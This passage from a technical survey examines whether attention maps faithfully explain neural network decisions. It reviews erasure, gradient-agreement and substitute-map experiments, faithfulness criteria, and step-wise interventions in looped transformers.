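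| Data set | Only removing the top sentence changed the answer | Neither removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 87.7% |

In the remaining 2% to 5% of documents, removing the random sentence changed the answer, whether or not removing the top one also did. The top sentence therefore matters more than a random one. But in at least 84% of documents, the network gave the same answer without the top sentence, although it typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Repetition probably explains part of this. If several sentences of a question mention sport, any one of them is enough to classify it.

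To allow for repetition, Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient alone took fewer still. In each of the 16 networks they tested whose vectors contain context, documents where the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Some networks kept their answer until almost all the items were gone.

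In networks whose vectors carry no context, the answer changed after far fewer removals, and attention generally ranked the items at least as well as the gradient did. These networks were somewhat less accurate. Among networks that attend directly to words, accuracy on Yahoo Answers was 72.3% without context and 75.5% with a recurrent layer that reads the whole text.

More recent erasure tests often remove increasing shares of the input. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) sets between 5% and 30% of the features to zero but keeps the input the same length, so a shorter input can't cause a drop in performance. One of its rankings, attention rollout, combines the weights of successive layers. Removing the features that rollout ranked highest lowered performance more than removing the same number at random. This supports the combined ranking, but not necessarily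 a map of any one layer.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, computed with the attention weights held constant. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting a word from the input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means about 70% of the pairs agree.

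The table shows average correlations for some of their data sets. Where there are two values, each is for one of the two classes. The LSTM is bidirectional.

| Data set | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No context: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
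| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes, hospital discharge summaries | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

One weakness of this test is that τ counts every pair of words equally, including pairs that hardly matter. In the restaurant example, attention and leave-one-out agree on seven of the nine pairs that aren't tied, so τ is 0.56. Both disagreements are about "but" and a neutral word, and removing any one of these words changes the probability by no more than about one percentage point. In a text of 179 words, the average length in the IMDB set, most pairs could be like this.

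Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem but doubted that it explained their results. Noise from unimportant words should also lower the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out, but that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between leave-one-out and attention. The networks without context receive the same unimportant words and have much higher correlations, which again suggests that the low correlations are largely due to the LSTM's mixing of words.

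Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and did not challenge it. But nobody has shown the gradient or leave-one-out to be faithful either, so low agreement can't establish which measure is wrong. Jain and Wallace conceded this too. *Order in the Court* (2021) attributes a more practical question to Bastings and Filippova: if gradients are good enough to judge attention by, why not use them as the explanation?

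### Shuffled weights and substitute maps

For the shuffling test, Jain and Wallace kept each text's word vectors fixed and randomly shuffled its attention weights 100 times. They recorded the median change in the output, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For many texts, this median change was small even when the original map had one very large weight.

The five weights in the restaurant example can be arranged in 120 ways. Two-thirds of these arrangements still give the answer "negative", but the median change in the probability of "negative" is 17 percentage points. For a negative film review in Jain and Wallace's paper, the median change was 0.6 points. Rearranging the weights therefore affects the restaurant network's output much more than the film network's, which barely changes.

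For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for the question-answering tasks. They measured the difference between the two maps with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both maps with their average. It is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps with no word in common. For many texts, the search found weights whose map had a divergence close to 0.69 from the original. In the film review, the original map highlights "waste" and the substitute highlights "was", but the network gives the review the same 1% probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading.

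The restaurant sentence also has such a substitute. If "but" gets a weight of 0.925, "dreadful" gets 0.075 and the other words get zero, the average score is again exactly 1.15. The divergence between the two maps is 0.36.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this doesn't count against the original map, for two reasons. First, the network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others, and nothing suggests that it would ever put a weight of 0.925 on "but". Second, a map can offer one explanation among several, so finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

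*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) remarks that both sides of the dispute rely mainly on experiments, but algebra explains part of the result. With n words, n − 1 weights can vary freely, because the weights must add up to 1. If the answer depends on a single weighted average, fixing that average removes one more degree of freedom. A review of 179 words still has 177 degrees of freedom, so it would be surprising if the search failed.

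The search for very different weights that give the same output can fail when the answer depends on a few words. In the restaurant example, an average near 3 requires almost all the weight to be on "dreadful". Jain and Wallace found that for the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot and very different substitutes were hard to find, although they were easy to find for patients without diabetes. They suspect this is because a few words clearly indicate the disease.

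Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore asked for more than a separate substitute for each text. They trained a whole second network to imitate the outputs of the first while producing different maps. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(y′, y) − λ · KL(a′ ‖ a)

where y′ and a′ are the class probabilities and attention weights of the new network, and y and a are those of the original. TVD is the change in output used in the shuffling test, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger λ pushes the maps further apart.

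Such networks exist. The table shows the most accurate ones with an average divergence of at least 0.4.

| Data set | F-score of the original | F-score of the substitute | Divergence between the maps | Average change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.41 | 0.015 |
| Anemia, hospital discharge summaries | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.51 | 0.036 |
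| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.41 | 0.014 |

When Wiegreffe and Pinter set λ to 0, so that the new network only had to match the outputs, the divergence was between 0.04 and 0.10. The substitutes in the table are therefore far outside the ordinary variation for that kind of training. They accept that this supports the claim that the weights are easy to manipulate, but say that searching separately for each text greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

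Later accounts sometimes make their result sound more favourable to attention than it was. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as showing that the weights can't change significantly without affecting performance. That fits the most extreme substitute on Diabetes, where the F-score fell to 0.643. But on IMDB, a substitute with a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, still had an F-score of 0.888.

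The disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. If a map only has to be plausible, a second plausible map doesn't count against it. If it has to show why the network gave this answer and no other, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense. A substitute map shows that the answer didn't require this particular distribution of weight, but it doesn't refute the erasure test's finding that "dreadful" contributed to the answer for the restaurant sentence.

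### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether attention was useful on these tasks. They trained the same LSTM network with equal weights on all words and compared the F-scores.

| Data set | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
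| AG News, world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They dropped the two news sets from the rest of their study, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens some of the evidence against attention, since the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results come from 20 Newsgroups. If a network of this kind is used to sort newsgroup posts, its map probably still explains little, but that finding can't be extended to tasks on which attention matters.

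The network with equal weights is trained separately, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the original network's decisions didn't depend on its attention weights. Shuffling the attention weights in the original network tests this directly. For recurrent attention models, the closest result is Hudson and Manning's experiment with MAC, which became much less accurate when they replaced the attended words with the complete question.

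To see how much maps vary by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the model from different random seeds. On SST, the maps stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes, the maps differed widely between ordinary copies, so it is less impressive that the substitute maps for those patients were also very different. This chance variation is a reason to doubt both the substitute test and the original map for those patients.

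Their most favourable evidence comes from a smaller network that processes each word separately. They forced this network to use a given set of attention weights during training and testing, and measured how well it classified.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
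| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained substitute | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The substitute network's weights were much worse on three of the four data sets, even though that network had matched the LSTM's answers. The original and substitute maps are therefore not interchangeable. Anemia was the exception, partly because the substitute in this test differed less from the original there than on the other data sets.

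This shows that the LSTM's weights contain useful information about the task, but not that the LSTM's decision depended on the highlighted words. As in a combinatorial shortcut, the choice of which words to highlight could have given the smaller network part of the answer. The weights would then help the smaller network even if they didn't explain the LSTM's decision.

### Inputs unlike the training data

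Deleting "dreadful" from the restaurant sentence leaves "nice room but food", which hardly anyone would write. If the network's answer changes, the cause could be the missing evidence or the odd input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that evaluations typically delete words or replace them with fixed values, and argues for testing with inputs that resemble the training data. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that the network would never produce is a version of the same argument.

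Masking words can lower a network's accuracy simply because the network wasn't trained on masked text. Retraining is one way to avoid this problem. Madsen and colleagues replaced the words that an explanation ranked highest with a neutral mask token, a tenth of each text at a time, and trained a new network on the altered texts. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall further than it does after masking random words.

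This test can miss a faithful ranking when a text repeats information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", the original network might use only "great". After that word is masked, a new network can learn the opinion from "liked" and be just as accurate. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking after each round of masking, so that "liked" would move to the top and be masked next. On the Diabetes data, the gradient passed the test only with this correction.

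They tested attention, the gradient and two related measures on eight data sets from the dispute, using Jain and Wallace's LSTM design. They also tested the gradient measures on RoBERTa, a transformer. No measure was consistently best, and whether a measure passed depended on both the network and the task. Switching from attention to gradients, as Bastings and Filippova recommend, therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Attention concentrated on fewer words, which makes a map easier to read. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and weren't reliably better.

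Each round of retraining produces a new network. The result therefore describes how well a ranking works for a network design and a task, but it can't be used to determine why one trained network gave a particular answer.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by training a model once on partly masked texts. Researchers can then mask words in any text and test the same model. The paper counts a ranking as faithful only if masking words by that ranking lowers performance more than masking random words does. It also checks at each round that the masked text still resembles the training data.

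In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general condition they call validity. A test counts only if training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, so a masked word is an ordinary input for it. They also require agreement, which means the explanation must predict in advance, within a set tolerance, how much the output will change.

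Validity is a sensible requirement, but most published attention maps come from networks that don't meet it. Training on masked words also covers only changes to the words, not setting an attention weight to 0 while leaving the word in place. Dropout on the attention weights removes random weights during training, so small erasures are less unusual for networks trained with it. Replacing the whole map is still far from anything that happens in their training.

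### Criteria that disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations of the same answer in opposite orders. Sufficiency tests whether the model still supports its answer when given only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness tests whether that support falls when the highlighted words are removed. Infidelity uses the explanation's values to predict how the output will change under many small alterations, and averages the squared errors.

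The restaurant sentence can show this for two of them. Suppose each explanation highlights two words, and the remaining weights are rescaled as before.

| Highlighted words | Probability of "negative" with only these words | Probability of "negative" without these words |
|---|---|---|
| dreadful, room | 94% | 31% |
| dreadful, but | 93% | 19% |
| dreadful, nice | 79% | 65% |

The pair "dreadful" and "room" ranks first on sufficiency, because "room" is neutral and has too little weight to dilute "dreadful" much. On comprehensiveness, "dreadful" and "but" ranks first, because removing both words takes away more support for "negative". The pair "dreadful" and "nice" ranks last on both criteria, although these two words get the most attention. "Nice" strongly affects the output, but in the opposite direction.

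Shanklin and colleagues think the general requirement of faithfulness leaves several choices open, such as which comparisons to make and how to combine them, though they do not conclude that faithfulness is meaningless. They think the use of the explanation has to justify those choices. For an attention map, that means stating the claim before choosing a test. Sufficiency is the appropriate test for a claim that two words were enough for the answer, and comprehensiveness is the appropriate test for a claim that the network depended on them.

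A test can also favour one method because it removes different amounts of text for different methods. In the tests that Huang and Chan examined, each word's importance value, between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping that word, so a method with generally high values keeps more text. On film reviews, random values seemed more faithful than raw attention because they scored 0.132 for sufficiency against 0.052, where higher is better, but they kept an average of 80 words while attention kept 17.

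Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's values to a power chosen so that every method has the same expected number of kept words. For example, 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.40, while their square roots, 0.80 and 0.40, average 0.60. The order of the words stays the same. The table shows the results for two language models after this correction, averaged over five data sets and many amounts of kept text.

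| Test | Raw attention | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping important words | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.427 and 0.365 |
| Removing important words | 0.768 and 0.507 | 0.779 and 0.499 |

Raw attention from the last layer beats random values when the test keeps important words, but does about as well as random values when the test removes important words. The first result supports the modest claim that attention finds useful words, but not the claim that the model needs those words.

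Explanations can do equally well on a test and still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares three gradient-based explanations of networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the location that an explanation ranked highest changed the network's decision about equally often for all three, and the average share of changed decisions differed by at most 0.02. But the explanations disagreed about which kind of constraint mattered most. The paper also ran the test on networks with random parameters. For one network design, altering the top location changed 47% of decisions after training and 27% with random parameters, so a high rate of changed decisions partly reflects how sensitive the network is to any alteration.

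### Two recent results

A map can also fail a simpler test, which compares cases where the model succeeded with cases where it failed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the conditions that produced most of the failures, the model paid as much attention to "do not" when it failed as when it succeeded, with an average weight of 0.006 in both cases. The forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These figures average over heads, so they could hide a difference in a single head, but the averaged map can't explain why the model failed.

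Joshi and Hauskrecht (October 2026) report a more encouraging result for a time-series network. In *CVTA*, they predict hospital patients' next measurements from each variable's latest value, the time since it was measured, and its recent trend. The network attends once to all the variables, in two parallel branches. On a data set with 37 variables, they set the three largest attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest, following Serrano and Smith. The mean squared error rose roughly 19-fold, from about 0.0023 to 0.0440. Setting the three smallest weights to zero changed it by about 0.00001.

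The effect differed a lot between the measurements the network predicted. For oxygen saturation, the error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996. For troponin I, a marker of heart damage, it rose only from 0.0638 to 0.0759.

Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The top variables clearly affected the predictions, but comparing them with the three lowest-weighted variables is a weak test, because by the formula for erasure, removing items with almost no weight changes almost nothing, whatever information they contain. A comparison with three randomly chosen variables would have been a harder test.

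Rescaling may also have exaggerated the effect. In the creatinine example from one patient, the three largest weights add up to 0.91. Removing them and rescaling the rest makes each remaining weight about 11 times larger, which could produce a read-out that never occurred in training. The network also adds its attention-based corrections to the latest measured value, which reaches the prediction through a bypass. The test therefore shows that the highlighted variables matter for the correction, but the map leaves out the measured value to which the correction is added.

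## Testing a single step

Erasing or shuffling a map's weights is simplest when a network attends only once. When it attends several times, changing a weight at an early step changes that step's read-out. It also changes the state that later steps use as their query, so their weights change too. Finding out what a single step does requires measuring these two effects separately.

### What reaches the classifier

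In the network by Tang and colleagues, each step computes u(t) = r(t) + W · u(t−1), where W is a trained matrix that all steps share. Replacing u(t−1) with its own formula, then u(t−2) and so on, gives the state that the classifier receives after T steps:

u(T) = Σₜ W^(T−t) · r(t) + W^T · u(0)

Each read-out is a weighted sum of word vectors. The direct contribution of word i at step t is therefore

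a(t,i) · W^(T−t) · x(i)

The attention map shows only a(t,i), so it leaves out the effect of W. If W halves every vector and the network has five steps, the read-out of step 1 counts a sixteenth as much as that of step 5, even though the map uses the same colour scale for both. If W lengthens vectors instead, the early steps count the most. Without W, all the read-outs count equally. Tang and colleagues also tried this version, and it worked slightly worse.

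A user who has the trained network can compute the direct contributions exactly. The user can then take the dot product of each contribution with the vector the classifier uses to score "negative", which gives a grid with one number per word and step. These numbers and the part that comes from u(0) add up to the network's score for "negative", apart from any constant the classifier adds.

This grid holds the weights fixed, so it leaves out how an early step affects later weights. In this network, that effect comes only through v · u(t−1), a shift that is the same for every word and so can't change their ranking. If a step's read-out changes by d, the shift at the next step changes by v · d. If v · d is 0, the next step's weights don't change.

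### Direct and total effect

A made-up example with two words and two steps shows how much the second route can matter. Each word vector is a single number, −1 for "great" and 2 for "dreadful", and higher numbers mean more negative opinions. The starting query is 0, W is 0.5, and a word's score is tanh(x(i) + u(t−1)). The logistic function turns the final state into the probability of "negative".

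| Word | Weight at step 1 | Direct contribution of step 1 | Weight at step 2 | Direct contribution of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| dreadful | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.25 |

The four contributions add up to 1.64, which gives a probability of 84%. "Dreadful" has more weight at step 1 but contributes more at step 2, because W halves what step 1 passes on.

To test step 1, we give both words a weight of 0.5 there and run step 2 in two ways.

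| Step 1 | Step 2 | Weight of "dreadful" at step 2 | Final state | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Original weights | 0.62 | 1.64 | 84% |
| Equal weights | Original weights, held fixed | 0.62 | 1.12 | 75% |
| Equal weights | Weights recomputed | 0.81 | 1.68 | 84% |

The direct effect of the change, with the later weights held fixed, is to lower the final state by 0.52. The total effect, with the later weights recomputed by the network, is to raise it by 0.04, because step 2 makes up for the loss. In the original run, the state after step 1 is large and pushes both scores towards the top of the tanh curve, where they lie close together. After the change, the state is smaller, so the scores lie further apart and "dreadful" gets more weight.

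The procedure for a real network is the same:

1. Run the network normally and record all the weights and the output.
2. Replace the weights of one step and run the remaining steps with their recorded weights. The change in the output is the direct effect.
3. Make the same replacement again, but let the network recompute the later weights. The change in the output is the total effect.
4. Repeat this for every step and for many sentences.

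For the last step, both effects are the same because there are no later weights.

Equal weights are a natural replacement for the step's attention weights because they favor no word and still add up to 1, but they may be unlike any weights the network produces. Weights from another sentence of the same length and a similar form are more realistic. Weights from another step of the same sentence always have the right length, and using them shows whether the result depends on this step's particular weights.

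| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The answer depends on where this step attended, and later steps don't make up for the change. |
| Large | Small | Later steps compensate. |
| Small | Large | The step matters mainly because it sets the queries of later steps. |
| Small | Small | The answer hardly depends on where this step attended, perhaps because several words carry the same information. |

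In a looped transformer, holding the later attention weights fixed blocks fewer of the paths through which the altered states can affect the output. These states still change the value vectors in later loops and pass through the other layers, so the direct effect includes everything except the effect of changes in later attention weights.

### Swapping the attention of one loop

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, swapped attention weights between runs of looped transformers. Their small models receive a graph in which every node points to one other node, and must name the node eight moves from a starting node. The models run the same two-layer block six times. Wu and colleagues then left the block unchanged and trained a linear layer that adjusts the state after the sixth loop so that one extra loop advances the answer by exactly one node.

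They ran the extra loop with and without this adjustment and swapped only the second layer's attention weights at the answer position between the two runs. Each run kept its own value vectors. They also tested a lightly fine-tuned version of Ouro-2.6B on stories in which people pass on a letter, asking who held it after eight transfers. For this test, they made the swap in sixteen selected heads in the fourth and final loop.

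| State | Attention weights | Graph models, correct | Ouro, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Own | 39.2% | 0 of 256 |
| Unadjusted | From the adjusted run | 61.6% | 248 of 256 |
| Adjusted | Own | 99.7% | 251 of 256 |
| Adjusted | From the unadjusted run | 68.1% | 0 of 256 |

In Ouro, the weights of these heads account for almost all of the adjustment's effect. Using weights from the wrong loop or from an unrelated graph produced no correct answers, nor did swapping only the value vectors. In the graph models, the weights account for part of the effect, and the size of that part varies between training runs.

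A second experiment separated where a head attends from the information it reads there. Suppose node C leads to D in one graph and to E in another. If the run on the second graph is given the attention weights from the first run, it should look up C in its own graph and answer E. This happened in 77.8% of cases in the graph models and 71.1% in Ouro. If it is given the heads' complete output from the first run instead, it should answer D. This happened in 80.9% of cases in the graph models and 93.8% in Ouro.

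This is some of the best evidence that attention weights at a single step can determine an answer. It comes from selected heads and, in the graph models, from states that a trained layer had adjusted. Both experiments also changed the last loop the model ran, so no later loop could compensate for the change.

Compensation is a concern in Ouro. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tried to replace one item, such as a country or a month, with another in the model's internal state. This worked in 38% of cases when the replacement was enforced in loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21%, 29% and 25% when it was enforced in just one of them. The paper attributes this to the model rebuilding the original content. No loop follows loop 4, so later loops can't explain the low figure there, and some changes may come too late. These interventions changed states, not attention weights, but they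 are a good reason to measure both the direct and the total effect.

### Skipping a step

Skipping a step often can't show what that particular step contributes. In the network by Tang and colleagues, all the steps share their parameters, so skipping either the second or the fourth of five steps gives exactly the same result as a four-step run. To remove the contribution of step 2 in particular, a user has to drop its read-out but still apply W, so that u(2) = W · u(1).

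The same is true of any looped model that has nothing specific to each step. Skipping is more informative in MAC, where each step has some parameters of its own. It also works for the visual puzzle model in *LoopViT* (Shu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), because that model adds a different learned vector to the state at each step.

A model can also skip several loops if something else supplies their result. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates a late state from the state after the first loop. In a model with twelve loops, one version predicts the state after loop 11 and then runs only loop 12. The paper reports that the original model can continue from a predicted state, and that one or two real loops are enough for inference in several designs. The skipped loops may still compute something useful, since the predictor has to reproduce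 their combined result. But if the predictor succeeds, the answer doesn't depend on the model carrying out each attention step on the map.

This kind of replacement is cleanest when only the state passes between loops. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes such a model, in which no attention connects one loop to the next. In the programming model of Yang and colleagues, later loops also attend to stored vectors from the first loop, so replacing the state leaves a second source of information in place.

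### Stopping early and decoding each step

Another test is to apply the classifier to the state after every step. If the answer is "negative" from step 2 onwards, the later steps didn't change it in this run. If the answer changes at step 4, that step is worth examining. The accuracies that Tang and colleagues report for one to nine steps can't replace this test, because they come from separately trained networks. A network trained with only one step may use it differently from the way a network trained with nine steps uses its first.

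Olszowiec and colleagues decoded eight looped language models after every iteration. They recorded the first iteration after which the most likely token never changed.

| Models | Tokens decided at iteration 1 | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro (four versions), Parcae and Rec-OLMo | 76–89% | 90% by iteration 2 or 3 on most data sets |
| LoopUS | 33% | 96% by iteration 2 |
| Huginn | 33% | 90% by iteration 8 to 11 of 16 |

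For most tokens in the first group, a map of iteration 4 shows attention after the model had already chosen the token. Even so, 73–88% of the total change in these models' output probabilities came after that choice, mostly in favour of the chosen token. The averages include many tokens that are easy to guess from the preceding text, so they may not describe the few tokens on which an answer depends.

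More steps can also make a correct prediction worse. The two Ouro models trained for reasoning predicted the next token of the prompt best at iteration 1 or 2 on most data sets. By the last iteration, log-loss, which penalises low probabilities for the correct token, was 5% higher than at the first iteration for one model and 22% higher for the other.

Decoding assumes that the output layer works on intermediate states. This is reasonable for Ouro, whose training included predictions at every loop. The assumption failed for the looped language models in *CHASE* (2026), which use state-space layers, an alternative to attention. Their intermediate states were poorly calibrated for the output layer, and skipping loops worked only after the model had been adapted to skipping. A wrong answer at step 2 can therefore mean that the information isn't there yet, or that the output layer can't decode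 it in that form.

Stopping a single token early causes another problem, because later tokens still need to attend to it. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) notes that a stopped token has no keys or values for the remaining loops, so the user has to fill them in. Reusing those from the loop where it stopped introduces an error that grows with the number of loops since then. In the paper's models, the keys of a token that kept running differed from its earlier ones by 11–14% after one more loop and by 35–50% after six. Computing new keys and values from a copy of the token's last state failed. Stopping all tokens at the same loop avoids the problem.

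LoopViT decodes its prediction after each step to determine whether to stop. It computes the entropy of the predicted colours, averaged over the puzzle's pixels, and stops if the average is below 0.05. Low entropy means the model is confident, but its prediction may still be wrong. Shu and colleagues report that errors decrease from step to step while attention moves from broad exploration to focused execution. This correlation doesn't show that the narrower attention caused the improvement.

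### When attention settles or drifts

If a map stops changing, the model may have converged. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* proves a limit on how much attention can change between two loops. For one layer, let X(t) be the matrix of its input vectors at loop t and A(t) its attention matrix. Then

‖A(t) − A(t−1)‖ ≤ (B · κ / √d) · ‖X(t) − X(t−1)‖

Here ‖ ‖ measures the size of a matrix, B is an upper limit on the size of X(t), κ is the size of the product of the trained query and key matrices, and d is the length of the query vectors. If the inputs stop changing, the attention weights must stop changing too.

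The paper tested four looped models on 256 math word problems, comparing each layer's state with its state after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model approached a fixed point quickly, while Ouro-1.4B's state kept drifting. Even so, Ouro's attention looked very similar from loop to loop during the first eight loops and drifted noticeably only later. Steady attention therefore doesn't prove that the state has settled, so the formula can't be used in reverse.

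Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar split with a simpler measure. They counted a token as settled if its last state changes were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. In the three models that receive the prompt again at every loop, 98–100% of tokens settled, compared with 93–96% in Ouro-2.6B and only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B. Even in Huginn, where nearly all states settled, the most likely token changed about 1.5 times on average along the way. It makes sense to print the size of each state change and the decoded answer next to the map.

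*A Mechanistic Analysis* tested whether stability itself matters by training small models that differ only in ρ, which controls how much of the old state each loop carries over. Training used at most 16 loops. With ρ at 0.25, each layer's attention pattern stayed constant up to 128 loops. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing, attention drifted and predictions got worse beyond the trained range.

*Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such drift in LoopVL, the model for pictures and text. When the question is about a television, attention spreads out and away from the television as the number of loops increases. On ChartQA, a test with questions about charts, the model's score fell from 76.3 with two cycles to 56.8 with three and 14.7 with four.

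They then added small trained modules that limit and correct how much each cycle changes the state, while keeping the original model frozen. With these modules, attention stayed on the television, and the ChartQA scores were 74.4, 74.0 and 72.6. The modules act on the state, which affects both the attention and the answer, so these results don't establish that wandering attention causes the model's failures. The evidence about attention also consists of example pictures. Giving the fourth cycle of the original model the attention weights from the second could settle the question. If the answers recovered, the wandering attention would be at fault.

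### Probing with and without interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal vectors. Unlike decoding, which uses the network's own output layer, a probe can also find information that the network never uses.

In *Explaining a Neural Attention Model for Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification Using Diagnostic Classification*, Meijer, Frasincar and Trușcă (2021) probed a network that classifies opinions about one aspect of a restaurant. The network alternates between attending to the words around the aspect and to the aspect itself, and they ran it for ten steps instead of the usual three. For each word at each step, the probes predicted its part of speech, whether it expresses an opinion, whether it relates to the aspect, and whether it expresses an opinion about the aspect. Accuracy was about the same at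 step 1 and step 10, and Meijer and colleagues conclude that all the steps contain roughly the same information.

The probes' input makes this result almost inevitable. At each step, the input vector for a word is its contextual vector multiplied by its attention weight. The contextual vector is the same at all ten steps, so a word's ten input vectors differ only in length. The steps could still differ in what they add to the network's state, which combines all the words. Testing that would require probing the combined state or, better, changing a step and measuring the effect on the answer.

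Liang and colleagues, whose looped transformers follow chains of relations between entities, used interventions and treated their attention maps as only descriptive. Their models repeat three layers with two heads each. They trained them on chains of up to 11 relations, with only the final answers as targets. In the model whose attention peak moves along the relations, the map suggests that the answer position holds the current entity and applies one relation at a time.

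Decoding supported this explanation. On chains of 14 relations, the answer position contained the expected entity after every loop tested, while the relation positions almost never did. Liang and colleagues then replaced the state at the answer position with the state from another example. If the explanation is right, the model should apply the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. It did so in 95.2% of cases at the 14th relation, which is beyond the training range.

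They also tested what makes the attention peak move. When they gave the next relation's token the state it would normally have at a later loop, attention skipped that relation and went to the one after it. On longer chains, the model then applied the wrong relation, as predicted, in 54 of 58 cases. The token's state therefore seems to record whether the model has already used the relation.

Liang and colleagues also removed attention weights that a map of the answer row doesn't show. At every loop, they blocked attention from each relation after the 11th to the one before it and rescaled the other weights, but left the answer row alone. Accuracy on the later intermediate entities fell from 84.0% to 0.6%, while accuracy on the earlier ones fell only from 97.9% to 94.0%. The movement in the answer row depends on these connections between neighbouring relations.

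Their second model shows why decoding needs interventions. It stores each intermediate entity at a different position along the chain. Five loops after the model computed an entity, the output layer could still read it correctly in 96.9% of cases. But when Liang and colleagues copied this older state to a later position, the model could hardly use it for the next relation. The correct next entity had an average probability of at most 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh copy. Adding one fixed vector to the older state, calculated from the average difference between fresh and old states, raised the probability to 0.698.

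## Whether the sequence of attended words is a sequence of reasoning

Liang and colleagues could check the order of their models' steps because every relation in their chains has one correct intermediate answer. Most claims about order are based on much less evidence. For example, someone sees attention move from "shiny cubes" to "green blocks" and concludes that the network counted the cubes, counted the blocks, and then compared the two numbers.

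That conclusion depends on four assumptions. Each step has to carry out one operation, and the attended words have to show which one. The order has to come from the task, so copies of the model with other seeds or a few more steps should attend to the words in the same order. Later steps have to use what earlier steps produced. The task has to require several steps. If any of these assumptions is false, the map may still show correctly how the attention moved, but that movement is weak evidence of a line of reasoning.

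### Different copies, different orders

Kim and Lee (2019), in *Learning Dynamics of Attention*, trained the MAC network of Hudson and Manning on CLEVR with between 2 and 30 steps, using five seeds for each number of steps. For the question "Are there more green blocks than shiny cubes?", they plotted the word attention of five networks trained with 12 steps. The networks were about equally accurate, but their maps differed greatly.

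Different orders don't rule out reasoning, since a person can also count the blocks first or the cubes first. MAC's code raises a more basic doubt. In Hudson and Manning's paper, each control state feeds into the next query, but Kim and Lee point out that the official code omits this connection. The query at each step then depends only on the question and on that step's own parameters, so the network could compute all twelve rows of the word map at once, or in reverse, and get the same map. Attending to "cubes" at one step therefore can't cause the network to attend to "green" at the next. The steps do affect one another through the memory, but the word map doesn't show that.

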